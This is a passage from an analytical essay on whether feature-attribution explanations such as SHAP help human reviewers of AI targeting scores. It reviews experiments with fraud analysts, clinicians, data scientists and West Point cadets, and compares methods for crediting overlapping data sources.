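The same error can occur in any targeting system that fills in missing intercepts before it scores a person. Attribution can assign part of the score to the filled-in values, so the reviewer would see a contribution from intercepts that do not exist. The display should mark the source as absent and should not present any share of the score as evidence from it. If a language model writes the summary, a template with a field for absent sources is safer than an instruction to mention them. The Qwen models sometimes listed completed tests as missing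 when they wrote free prose about patients with complete data, but never when they used the template.

The percentages do not apply to targeting scores. They come from 307 people, one disease and one network design, and changing only the comparison raised one of them from 0% to 18%. The patients with complete data had also agreed to both a PET scan and a lumbar puncture, so they may differ from other patients.

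An agency would find the restoration test harder to run. It could hide the intercepts it had collected on a person, but if those intercepts had prompted it to track that person, the resulting detailed movement records would remain. *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness* (Kong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar leak in a model that judges sentiment from speech and video. The model's accuracy score was 0.64 when words were hidden after the software had encoded the whole sentence, but 0.61 when they were deleted beforehand, because the remaining words no longer carried traces of the missing ones.

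Every patient has an amyloid level, even if no one measures it, but a man who made no calls has no intercepts to restore. Developers therefore need to record why data are missing.

If he made calls that nobody collected, the agency could at least try plausible values for intercepts. Under the running example's assumptions, a man with movement and contacts of 1 would have intercepts between about 0.2 and 1.7 in 95% of cases, so model D would score him between 2.2 and 3.7 once the agency had collected his calls. A reviewer can use that range to see whether collecting them could change the decision, provided that people the agency never intercepted resemble those it did.

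## Fraud analysts and clinicians who were shown explanations

Even a correct explanation, with every missing source marked, might not improve a targeting reviewer's decisions. Researchers test whether explanations help by comparing the decisions people make with an explanation to those they make with only the model's output. In several of these experiments, explanations raised people's confidence but did not clearly improve their accuracy.

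Reviewers can err by accepting wrong advice, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines as over-reliance, or by rejecting correct advice, which it defines as under-reliance. Researchers often call over-reliance on a machine's advice "automation bias".

### Eight versions of SHAP in a fraud review

Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, ran the experiment that most resembles a targeting review. In it, 37 people completed 3,735 case reviews. Some cases were real card payments that might be fraudulent, and the rest came from public data on credit, income and pregnancy risks. The screen showed the model's risk score, the case's raw data and a bar chart of the four features with the largest SHAP values. Short sentences such as "Age value of 70 is high" described the bars.

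For each case, the reviewer chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. The bars came from one of eight versions of SHAP, chosen at random, which differ in how they fill in unknown features. Control cases had no explanation.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. An odds ratio is the odds under one condition divided by the odds under another, so a ratio of 1 means no change. Suppose a reviewer without an explanation feels strongly confident in 40% of cases. The odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. If the odds ratio for seeing an explanation is 1.58, the odds rise to 1.05, which is a probability of 51%.

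| Version of SHAP | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Baseline of averages | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Uniform random values | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| Marginal | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Counterfactual | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
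| Conditional on a range of scores | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |

The first two columns of figures compare each version against showing no explanation, and the last compares it against the average explanation. No version reliably improved accuracy. Conditional SHAP multiplied the odds of higher confidence by 1.58, with a standard error of 0.20, which gives a 95% range of about 1.23 to 2.02. Its ratio for accuracy was 0.99, with a standard error of 0.19 and a range of about 0.68 to 1.44.

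If reviewers were right in 80% of cases without an explanation, the accuracy range means that conditional SHAP could have lowered that to as low as 73% or raised it to as high as 85%. The experiment therefore rules out a large improvement but not a modest one. The evidence on confidence is stronger, though the paper's statement that explanations "consistently" increased it is a slight overstatement. All eight ratios are above 1, but the 95% range excludes 1 for only four of them.

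Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe the gap between confidence and accuracy as a severe risk of automation bias. The worry is reasonable, but the direct test would be whether explanations made people more likely to follow a wrong score, and they didn't report that. Reviewers did make many more mistakes when the model's score was further from the truth.

The conditional bars may have been inaccurate, because the researchers trained a neural network to estimate the SHAP values within milliseconds. For conditional SHAP, the network's top feature matched that of a slower reference calculation only 63% of the time, compared with 80% for marginal SHAP. The match rate was 53% for the counterfactual version, which raised confidence almost as much as the conditional one. The network was therefore least accurate on the two versions that raised confidence most, and reviewers apparently did not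 notice or did not mind.

People did not give better ratings for clarity or confidence to explanations that did better on the deletion, insertion or stability tests described earlier.

Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts, and many of the others knew machine learning well. Five of the seven researchers work for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, but the company would presumably have preferred to find that explanations help. Most importantly for overlapping sources, the researchers did not vary how strongly the inputs were correlated, so the experiment can't show whether correlation contributed to the extra confidence.

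### Clinicians and a biased model

Medical experiments have often found that AI advice improves diagnosis and that explaining the advice adds little. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with AI support. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further, but it increased trust and confidence. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026) reviews a similar experiment with 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% when the software also highlighted the parts of the image that influenced its prediction.

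These averages mix cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. Reviewers most need an explanation when the model is wrong, and an experiment in the medical journal JAMA tested that situation. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without.

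Each clinician first diagnosed two patients unaided and then six with AI predictions. For three of those six, the researchers had made the model systematically biased. The explanations were images that highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray on which the model had relied. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) gives the unaided accuracy as 73%, and Healthcare Dive reports how it changed:

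| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.0 |

The explanations recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points lost to the biased model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw that the model was using bones to diagnose pneumonia had good reason to ignore it, but the explanations rarely seem to have led them to do so.

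The clinicians worked with X-ray images rather than bar charts, and with written cases rather than real patients. But the experiment undermines a common argument for explanations, that people will catch a model's mistake once they can see what its output was based on. If an attribution showed that a man's score depended on the length of his Thursday calls, a reviewer might still accept the score.

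### Data scientists and SHAP plots

Training clinicians in how models work seems unlikely to be enough, because people who build models also misread these tools. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted income from census data. Five explored it with SHAP. The other six used a generalised additive model, which adds up one curve per feature, so plots of the curves show the model itself.

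The researchers had planted problems in the data. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, which made predictions jump at that age. They had also included education twice, once as a category and once as a number, which split its importance between the two columns. Four of the 11 participants noticed something odd about age, and three noticed the duplicated education data. On average, the participants found 2.5 of the six issues the researchers were testing for, yet rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

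The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis meant in an explanation of a single prediction, and more than half did not understand the plot at all. About half the participants saw false explanations, in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident in the model, but rated the explanations as no less reasonable and the model as no less ready for use.

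People with more machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. SHAP users read their plots less accurately than users of the additive model read theirs. This difference may partly reflect the models themselves, because the two groups looked at different ones, although the models were about equally accurate.

Other studies support this. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Weerts and others that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether a prediction was correct. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), Xuan, Small and colleagues tested 200 people on what four types of explanation, including feature importance, do and do not convey. They warn that people over-interpret what an explanation leaves unspecified. An attribution doesn't show whether its sources are independent, so a reviewer may guess whether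 they are.

### Military cadets and AI advice

No known public experiment has shown feature attributions to intelligence analysts or targeting staff. The nearest military evidence concerns AI advice without explanations. In *What is Human in Judgment*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to look at a picture before giving an answer. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

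The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Across all the easier trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, about the same as the public. This figure is hard to interpret because the researchers seem to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and about 44% of all rounds came with AI advice, which makes roughly 520 trials, and the researchers counted 516. If they did include those trials, in many of the "rejections" the cadet already had the right answer and kept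 it.

The researchers suggest that military education and training with AI may explain why the cadets did better, but the cadets were also much better at the task. During practice, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, who did little better than guessing. The researchers adjusted for this and the difference remained. They also surveyed the public in 2022 but the cadets in 2025, when AI was far more familiar.

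Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" as when told it was still in testing. The researchers had assigned correct and incorrect advice at random, so the label did not indicate whether the advice was right. They still see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, which it would be in ordinary life. A targeting display that described its scores as thoroughly tested might influence a reviewer similarly, even if the test had involved only seven phones.

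### Explanations that helped

Explanations sometimes help. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should. Attempts to improve reliance, through explanations and other means, improved it in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so the review gives little information about professionals.

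The clearest benefit of explanations comes from a trivia tournament. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) paired 23 experienced quiz players with 16 AI systems. On some questions, the human team first agreed on an answer, then saw the answers, confidence scores and written explanations of two AI teammates, and then made a final choice. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question helped the teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

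*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* provides a weaker hint from medicine. Participants diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the AI was wrong, their confidence fell by 0.154 on the study's scale if they saw which parts of the face it had used, compared with 0.056 if they saw only its prediction. When it was right, their confidence rose by 0.409 with explanations and 0.296 without. These changes were all in the right direction, but the standard errors were large.

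In both studies, the explanation pointed to something people could check, such as a clue in the question or part of a face. The data scientists who noticed the jump in predicted income at age 38 could also check it against the data. A bar labelled "movement: 0.92" gives a reviewer much less to check. A label such as "three visits to this address in May" would give her more, provided she had time to look up the visits.

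Being able to check an explanation doesn't always prevent mistakes, however. The clinicians in the JAMA experiment could see that the model was relying on bones, but most of the damage to their diagnostic accuracy remained. The quiz players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the AI was right. A vivid quotation from an intercepted phone call could likewise persuade a reviewer even if the software has mistranslated it.

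### Deciding before seeing the score

A common remedy is to make reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The cadets and the quiz players both did this, but neither experiment included a group that saw the advice first. The results therefore show how many errors remain with this remedy, but not how many it prevents.

Deciding before seeing an AI's recommendation can make people less willing to accept it. *ContextBuddy* (2025), a paper on software for analysts who investigate computer-security alerts, reports that delaying a recommendation can reduce over-reliance but may cause under-reliance, especially among experienced analysts who distrust AI. In the trivia tournament, teams missed chances to adopt a correct AI answer more often than they gave up a correct answer for a wrong one.

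In targeting, that trade may be worth making, depending on the mission. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a score may let a courier go free for now, but one who wrongly accepts it may get a civilian killed, which can't be reversed.

The reviewer's first judgement is useful only if she bases it on evidence the model didn't use. If she relies on the same phone records, she counts them twice. She also needs time to form a separate judgement, and a review of about 20 seconds leaves almost none.

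*ContextBuddy* takes another approach, called evaluative AI. The software presents evidence for and against each type of attack without recommending an answer. A targeting display could similarly list evidence against a man being a courier, but only if the system has that evidence, which SKYNET's classifier apparently lacked in Ahmad Zaidan's case.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that qualified experts should test and certify a system's performance instead of relying on explanations produced after the fact. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* gives this some support. Participants received AI advice along with information about the AI's performance, the contribution of each feature, or similar examples. All three groups detected 60% to 62% of the infections, compared with 10% when participants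 used a standard clinical rule. Feature contributions were therefore no more useful than information about the AI's performance.

Verification is much harder in targeting than in medicine. A throat swab can show whether a patient has strep, but an agency may never learn whether a man it watched was a courier, especially after a strike. Performance figures can also rest on very few known cases, as SKYNET's did. Good figures would help a reviewer decide how far to trust the system in general, but she would still need to know whether the data on a particular man was faulty.

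### Three bars that look like three confirmations

Conditional SHAP gave the man in the running example three shares of similar size, although model A used only his intercepts. A reviewer who saw these shares in a bar chart could easily count three separate reasons for suspicion. No known experiment has tested this, so the danger is an inference from the mathematics and related studies.

The error could be large. Suppose one man in 1,000 is a courier, and a suspicious reading from any source is ten times as common among couriers as among other men. One suspicious reading raises the probability that he is a courier from 0.1% to about 1%. Three independent readings raise it to about 50%. If all three sources repeat the same fact, the probability stays at about 1%, but a reviewer who counts three confirmations will put it at about 50%. Sources that overlap only partly would give a probability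 in between.

The data scientists provide the closest evidence that people would make this mistake. Eight of the 11 did not notice that two columns contained the same information about education, though they had the data and were asked about each column. One participant ran a separate test on the altered ages and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" Both analyses used the same faulty data, so comparing them could not reveal the fault.

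Agreement also strongly affected the quiz players. When a team's first answer was wrong and one of its two AI teammates gave the same wrong answer, the team's rate of failing to adopt a correct AI answer rose to 64.5%. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias and found that highly skilled teams were particularly susceptible. The AI teammates were whole systems rather than bars on a chart, but the players also had to decide how much weight to give an additional source that agreed.

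The evidence from the fraud experiment is more tentative. Reviewers tended to be less confident when an explanation concentrated the credit on a few features. Conditional SHAP spread credit most widely and raised confidence most, as expected if people count bars. But the version that used uniform random values spread credit almost as widely and hardly raised confidence, so something else must also have affected confidence.

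Analysts who know how their agency collects data might discount overlapping sources without prompting, but none of these experiments tested people with that knowledge. A fairly simple experiment could test this directly by showing three groups of analysts the same score and the same three bars. Researchers would tell the first group that the data came from three devices, tell the second that it all came from one phone, and show the third only the bars. Each analyst would then estimate the probability that the man was a courier. If the third group's estimates were close to the first group's, people would be reading the bars as separate confirmations.

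## Scoring each source alone and in combination

A bar can mislead partly because a single number cannot show whether a source matters by itself or only together with the others. An agency could instead give the reviewer one share for each whole source, or the score that each combination of sources would produce.

### One share for each source

*groupShapley* (2021) applies the Shapley formula to groups of features, so intercepts, movement and contacts could each be one group containing all of that source's columns. The paper recommends this for models whose developers built many features from a few data sources. Three groups have only eight combinations, so the calculation takes little compute.

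Grouping the columns by source before computing the shares removes the effect of how many columns each source supplies. In an earlier example, conditional SHAP attributed about 80% of a score to movement because movement supplied eight of ten nearly identical columns, although the model used only the intercept column. With grouping, each source gets about a third.

Adding up the shares of a source's columns does not always give the same result as grouping the columns first and giving each source one share. *groupShapley* proves that the two methods agree under certain conditions. They disagree, for example, when the score is three times the largest value among one intercept column and two movement columns. If all three columns are 1, and absent ones are set to 0, each column gets a share of 1, so movement gets 2 in total and intercepts get 1. Grouping the movement columns first gives each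 source 1.5.

Giving each source a third of the credit is still an odd result for a model that uses only intercepts. Grouping determines how to treat columns within a source, but not how to divide credit between sources. Aas and colleagues combined the Shapley values of a real dataset into twelve groups, and the marginal approximation still differed greatly from their conditional estimates for most groups. They formed the groups by clustering correlated features, which would not suit a targeting display, because highly correlated intercepts, movement and contacts could end up in one cluster. An agency would have to group columns by source, which requires provenance records.

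*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for models that multiply features together, shares assigned to groups of features can reproduce scores that shares assigned to single features cannot. Suppose a model gives a man one point if his intercepts and movement are both suspicious, and another if his movement and contacts are, so he scores 2 if all three are suspicious. No set of three shares, one per source, adds up to the right score for all eight combinations of suspicious sources. The best choice gives movement 1 and the others 0, which is wrong by one point when only movement is suspicious and again when all three sources are. Two group shares of 1 each, for "intercepts with movement" and "movement with contacts", reproduce all eight scores exactly.

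Each group combines sources, and movement belongs to both groups. Grouping the columns by source would again give one share to each of the three sources, with the same errors. The theorem therefore supports showing combinations of sources more than showing one bar per source. You et al. describe the result as one about correlated features, but the proof depends on which features the formula multiplies, whatever their correlation. They also stress that groups still produce errors if they don't match the terms of the formula.

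### The score for every combination

With three sources, an agency can show the score for each of the eight combinations. The table lists these scores for a man with values of 1.00 for intercepts, 0.99 for movement and 1.00 for contacts. Any source left out of a combination is set to the average, 0.

| Sources present | $3\max(I,M)$ | $3\min(I,M)$ | Model D, $I+M+C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
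| Intercepts | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Movement | 2.97 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Contacts | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Intercepts, movement | 3 | 2.97 | 1.99 |
| Intercepts, contacts | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Movement, contacts | 2.97 | 0 | 1.99 |
| All three | 3 | 2.97 | 2.99 |

The Shapley shares for intercepts and movement are 1.515 and 1.485 under the maximum, and 1.485 each under the minimum. A reviewer could hardly tell the two sets of shares apart on a bar chart. If she doubts the intercepts, she can check the row for movement and contacts, which leaves them out. The score there is 2.97 under the maximum and 0 under the minimum. Under the maximum, the score barely changes unless both intercepts and movement are dropped, in which case it falls to 0.

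The interaction between two sources puts this into one number. It is the part of the score that remains after crediting each source with what it produces alone:

$$v(I,M)-v(I)-v(M)+v(\varnothing).$$

For the maximum, the interaction is $3-3-2.97+0=-2.97$, because the model counts the overlapping part only once. For the minimum, it is $+2.97$, because neither source produces anything alone. Shapley shares hide this difference because they split the interaction equally between the sources. *Beyond feature attribution* (2026) makes the same criticism of additive explanations in general and proposes a method that reports main effects and interactions separately for a single prediction.

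For model D the interaction is $1.99-1-0.99+0=0$, although its sources are just as redundant as before. It is zero because the model adds the sources whether or not they repeat one another. An interaction computed by resetting sources to the average therefore shows redundancy in the model but not in the data.

To see redundancy in the data, the agency can replace each absent source with its best estimate from the sources present. With correlations of 0.9, model D gives 2.80 for intercepts alone, 2.77 for movement alone and 2.93 for the two together, so the interaction is $-2.64$. But model A ($3I$), which does not use movement, gives $-2.67$ in the same calculation. A reviewer needs both tables, because the second cannot show which sources the model uses.

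Neither table shows where the data came from. If the intercepts, movement and contacts all came from one phone, and that phone belongs to someone else, the reviewer should read the row with no sources.

The full table has 32 rows for five sources and 1,024 for ten. A shorter version could list the score with all sources, with none, with each source alone and with each source left out, which takes 12 rows for five sources. A computer can produce either version easily, but reviewing it may take a person more effort, and none of the studies in this section tested such a table on people.

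### Removing a source and training again

Resetting a source can also create a record unlike any the model was trained on. *Efficient Multimodal Beam Prediction* (Reza, Suvo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Its model uses a camera image and a drone's recorded position to choose which of 32 radio beams a ground station should use to communicate with the drone.

| Model | Input | Correct beam |
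|---|---|---|
| Trained on both sources | Both | 86.9% |
| Trained on both sources | Image, with position set to zeros | 8.5% |
| Trained on both sources | Position, with a black image | 44.6% |
| Trained on images only | Image | 84.3% |
| Trained on position only | Position | 60.7% |

The measured contribution of position is 78 percentage points in one test and less than 3 in the other. Because the researchers had scaled each position feature so that zero was the lowest value in the training data, the combined model treated the zeros as a real but very unusual position. An agency would face the larger loss if its intercept feed failed suddenly, but something closer to the smaller loss if it planned ahead to do without intercepts.

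Reza and colleagues also computed Shapley values from the separately trained models, using the 3.1% accuracy of guessing as the score with neither source. The image got 53.7 percentage points and position got 30.1. Their figures imply an interaction of about −55 points between the two, but this doesn't measure redundancy alone. Adding the gains of both single-source models to the guessing rate gives 142%, and accuracy can't exceed 100%, so at least 42 of those 55 points would appear however independent the sources were. Interactions are easier to interpret on a scale with no upper limit.

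Retraining a model without one source can make an important source look worthless. Suppose the true outcome is exactly $I+M+C$ (intercepts, movement and contacts), and each pair of sources has a correlation of 0.9. If an agency leaves out intercepts and fits a new linear model, the explained variance falls by only 1.8%. Leaving out only movement or only contacts has the same effect, so all three sources look dispensable, although any one of them alone explains 93% of the variance.

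König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, found in real data that a feature's score alone can differ from its leave-one-out score. In data on about 6,500 wines, citric acidity was one of the best single predictors of quality, but leaving it out barely worsened the predictions, mainly because volatile acidity carried much the same information. In data on Californian house prices, longitude and latitude had the highest leave-one-out scores, mostly because of their interaction. Neither is much use alone because both are needed to identify a location.

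Even retraining a model on every combination of sources may not reveal whether the sources overlap or interact. König and colleagues constructed two populations in which either source alone explains 50% of the variance in the outcome and both together explain 100%. In one, the sources are independent and their contributions add up. In the other, the sources have a correlation of 0.5 and also interact, and the two effects cancel exactly. To separate these effects, the researchers fit another model that can only add the two sources' contributions. Any variance it cannot explain comes from interaction. In the second population, interaction adds 26% of the variance and the overlap between the sources removes the same amount.

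Ontivero-Ortega, Faes and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition*, look for the set of other features that leaves a given feature with the least to add, and the set that leaves it with the most. Under their formulas, 1.8% of the variance in the $I+M+C$ example is the unique contribution of intercepts and 91.6% is redundant. They use "synergy" for any case in which other features make a feature more useful, even if only correlation is responsible, whereas König and colleagues count the effects of correlation separately. Two displays could therefore use "synergy" for different quantities.

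Janssen, Guan and Robeva (2023), in *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance*, want a feature's importance to stay the same when a duplicate of it is added. They first remove from the other features everything that the feature of interest can predict, and then measure what that feature adds. In the same example, intercepts, movement and contacts each get 93%. This is a sensible way to tell whether a source contains evidence, but the three figures add up to 280%, so nobody could present them as shares of the score.

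Comparing every combination of three sources requires training seven models, which is feasible. The small number of known cases is a greater obstacle. With only seven courier phones, a difference between two retrained models could easily be due to chance.

### Unique, shared and synergistic information

Information theory offers a more general way to describe overlap. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, divides what two sources reveal about an outcome into four parts: information that only the first source has ($U_1$), information that only the second has ($U_2$), information that both have ($R$), and synergistic information, which appears only when someone looks at both together ($S$). If $T$ is the amount that a source or pair of sources reveals, then

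$$T_1=U_1+R,\qquad T_2=U_2+R,\qquad T_{12}=U_1+U_2+R+S.$$

One bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Suppose intercepts and movement data each give a yes-or-no reading, and half the population gets a yes on each.

| Population | Intercepts reveal | Movement reveals | Both reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The readings always agree, and the outcome equals them | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
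| The readings are independent, and the outcome is whether they differ | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
| The readings are independent, and the outcome has four types, one for each pair of readings | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The one bit must be shared when the readings always agree, and synergistic when the outcome is whether they differ. With four types of outcome, the equations allow any amount of shared information between 0 and 1 bit, as long as there is an equal amount of synergy.

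Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021) explain in *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection* that three known quantities can't determine four unknown parts, so a further definition is needed. Williams and Beer's own measure takes, for each outcome, the smaller of the amounts of information the two sources provide about it. In the four-type population, this gives one shared bit, one synergistic bit and no unique bits. Wollstadt and colleagues prefer BROJA, a measure named after its five inventors' initials, which gives each source one unique bit and no shared bits.

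BROJA seems clearly better because the two readings are independent and concern different things. With a display based on Williams and Beer's measure, a reviewer would see two unrelated sources described as half redundant. But BROJA handles only two sources at a time, and the estimator that Wollstadt and colleagues used needs data in discrete categories.

Under either definition, the bits are averages over a population. The man whose three sources agree and the man with the same intercepts but average movement and contacts belong to the same population, so they would get the same decomposition. The decomposition can help an agency decide which sources to collect, but a reviewer can't use it to check whether the sources agree about a particular man.

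*Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations* (Amit, Kashyap and colleagues, 2025) turns the decomposition into a contribution score for models that combine images and text. It divides each source's unique information by the total unique information. If two sources always agree, neither has any unique information, and the score is zero divided by zero. If they are nearly identical, small estimation errors would decide the score, so it fails in the situation that matters most here. When the researchers replaced the text with meaningless filler, the text's share of the contribution fell only from 57% to 52%. This resembles the phantom attribution in the dementia model, which also credited a source that contained no information.

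Ittner, Bolikowski and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Synergy, Redundancy, and Independence in Global Model Explanations*, measure overlap from SHAP values. They treat two features as redundant to the extent that their SHAP values rise and fall together over many cases, once synergy is removed. With marginal SHAP, intercepts and movement in model D would be 81% redundant by this measure. In model A, movement always has a SHAP value of zero, so there is nothing to compare, even though movement repeats most of the information in the intercepts.

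### Changing each source until the prediction changes

*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) presents Counterfactual Modality Attribution, which replaces the average with more realistic substitutes. Generative models alter an image and its accompanying text until a classifier changes its prediction. The software then scores four combinations: both originals, the original image with the altered text, the altered image with the original text, and both altered versions. From these scores it computes a contribution for the image, one for the text and an interaction, using the same formula as above.

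In the controlled test, each input combined a picture of a digit with a text record containing a number. One classifier had learned to report the digit and another the number, so the researchers knew which source each relied on. The method identified that source correctly for all 100 inputs per classifier, as did InterSHAP, an existing method that also separates interactions. Hasić and colleagues drew the digit and the number independently, so the test doesn't cover sources that overlap.

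They also planted shortcuts, such as a hospital's mark on chest X-rays that gave away the label "abnormal". The method compares each case's contributions with those of a reference group and flags cases where they are unusual. The chance that it rated a random shortcut case as more unusual than a random ordinary one was 0.987 for the digits and 1.000 for the X-rays, compared with 0.985 and 1.000 for InterSHAP. At one threshold, the new method flagged every image shortcut and 74% of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. But there were only about 25 ordinary cases, and a method with a true false-alarm rate of 11% would produce no false alarms in 25 cases about one time in 20.

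Unlike InterSHAP, the method also shows the change that altered the prediction. It located the planted mark on the digits almost perfectly, and a reviewer could check a mark like that herself. Applying the method to a targeting system would require a generator of innocent phone records, which would be as hard to define as an innocent baseline for integrated gradients. The flagging would also miss reliance on a source that affects every case. If a random forest relied on travel for all its high scores, as SKYNET's may have done, that reliance would look normal.

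The software displays the contributions as percentages without their signs. With an average person as the altered version, the maximum model would show about a third each for intercepts, movement and interaction. A model in which the sources strengthened each other could show the same percentages. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge this and keep the signs for their own analysis, and a reviewer would need them too.

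Interactions made up a substantial share of the total on a realistic task. When the researchers applied the method to a commercial model answering questions about 47 skin-disease cases, that share was 28% to 38%, depending on the length of the text.

### Intervals for a source's contribution

None of the numbers so far has a margin of error. Chandy, Johnson and colleagues (2026) add one in *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Learning via Conformal Shapley Intervals*. They train a model on every combination of sources and define a source's contribution for one person as its Shapley share of the reduction in prediction error. They compute these contributions for people held out of training and use the spread to predict a range for the source's contribution for a new person with similar characteristics.

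With such an interval, a reviewer would be less likely to read much into a small difference between two bars. But the software computes the interval without retraining the models, so it mainly reflects how the contribution varies among people and does not directly show how it would change if the agency trained the models again. The contribution also measures how much a source helps to predict the truth, which can differ from how much the source raised a man's score.

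The researchers tested the method on 557 people from the Alzheimer's project that also supplied the dementia data, using amyloid, tau (another protein linked to the disease) and MRI measurements as the sources. Most of the improvement in predicting memory and thinking scores came from the first two sources selected, and a third sometimes made the predictions slightly worse. They also ran 36 significance tests on subgroups, and many of the p-values were 1.00. In a one-sided test like theirs, that means the estimated contribution was well below zero, so the source seems to have made predictions worse for that subgroup. The models had about 175 people to train on, so these results may reflect weaknesses in the models more than anything about the disease.

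Chandy and colleagues also prove that their method selects a nearly optimal set of sources. For classification, such as deciding whether a man is a courier, the proof assumes that the sources are approximately independent, both overall and among people with the same outcome. Sources that all come from one phone would violate this assumption badly.

### What each method needs

The methods also differ in the resources an agency with three sources needs to run them, and in what they substitute for a missing source.

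| Method | Question it can answer | Cost | What it assumes about an absent source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SHAP share per source | Which sources the model uses (marginal), or which contain evidence (conditional) | Eight average scores per man | Other people's values are a fair substitute |
| Table of combinations | Whether the score would survive without a source | Eight model runs per man for each way of filling in values | The average, or a guess from the other sources, can stand for "absent" |
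| Retraining without a source | Whether the remaining sources could replace it | Seven trained models, and enough known cases to compare them | The source is missing for everybody, including the people in the training data |
| Partial information decomposition | How far two sources overlap as evidence in a population | An estimate of how both sources and the outcome vary together | Nothing replaces it, but everyone in the data must have both sources |
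| Counterfactual Modality Attribution | Which source's content would have to change to alter the prediction | 45 to 71 seconds per case on one graphics processor, and a generative model for each source | A realistic altered version exists; a source left blank throughout gets no credit |
| Intervals for contributions | How much a source helps to predict the outcome for similar people, and how much that varies | Seven trained models, and labelled cases held back from training | Models trained without the source show what its absence costs |
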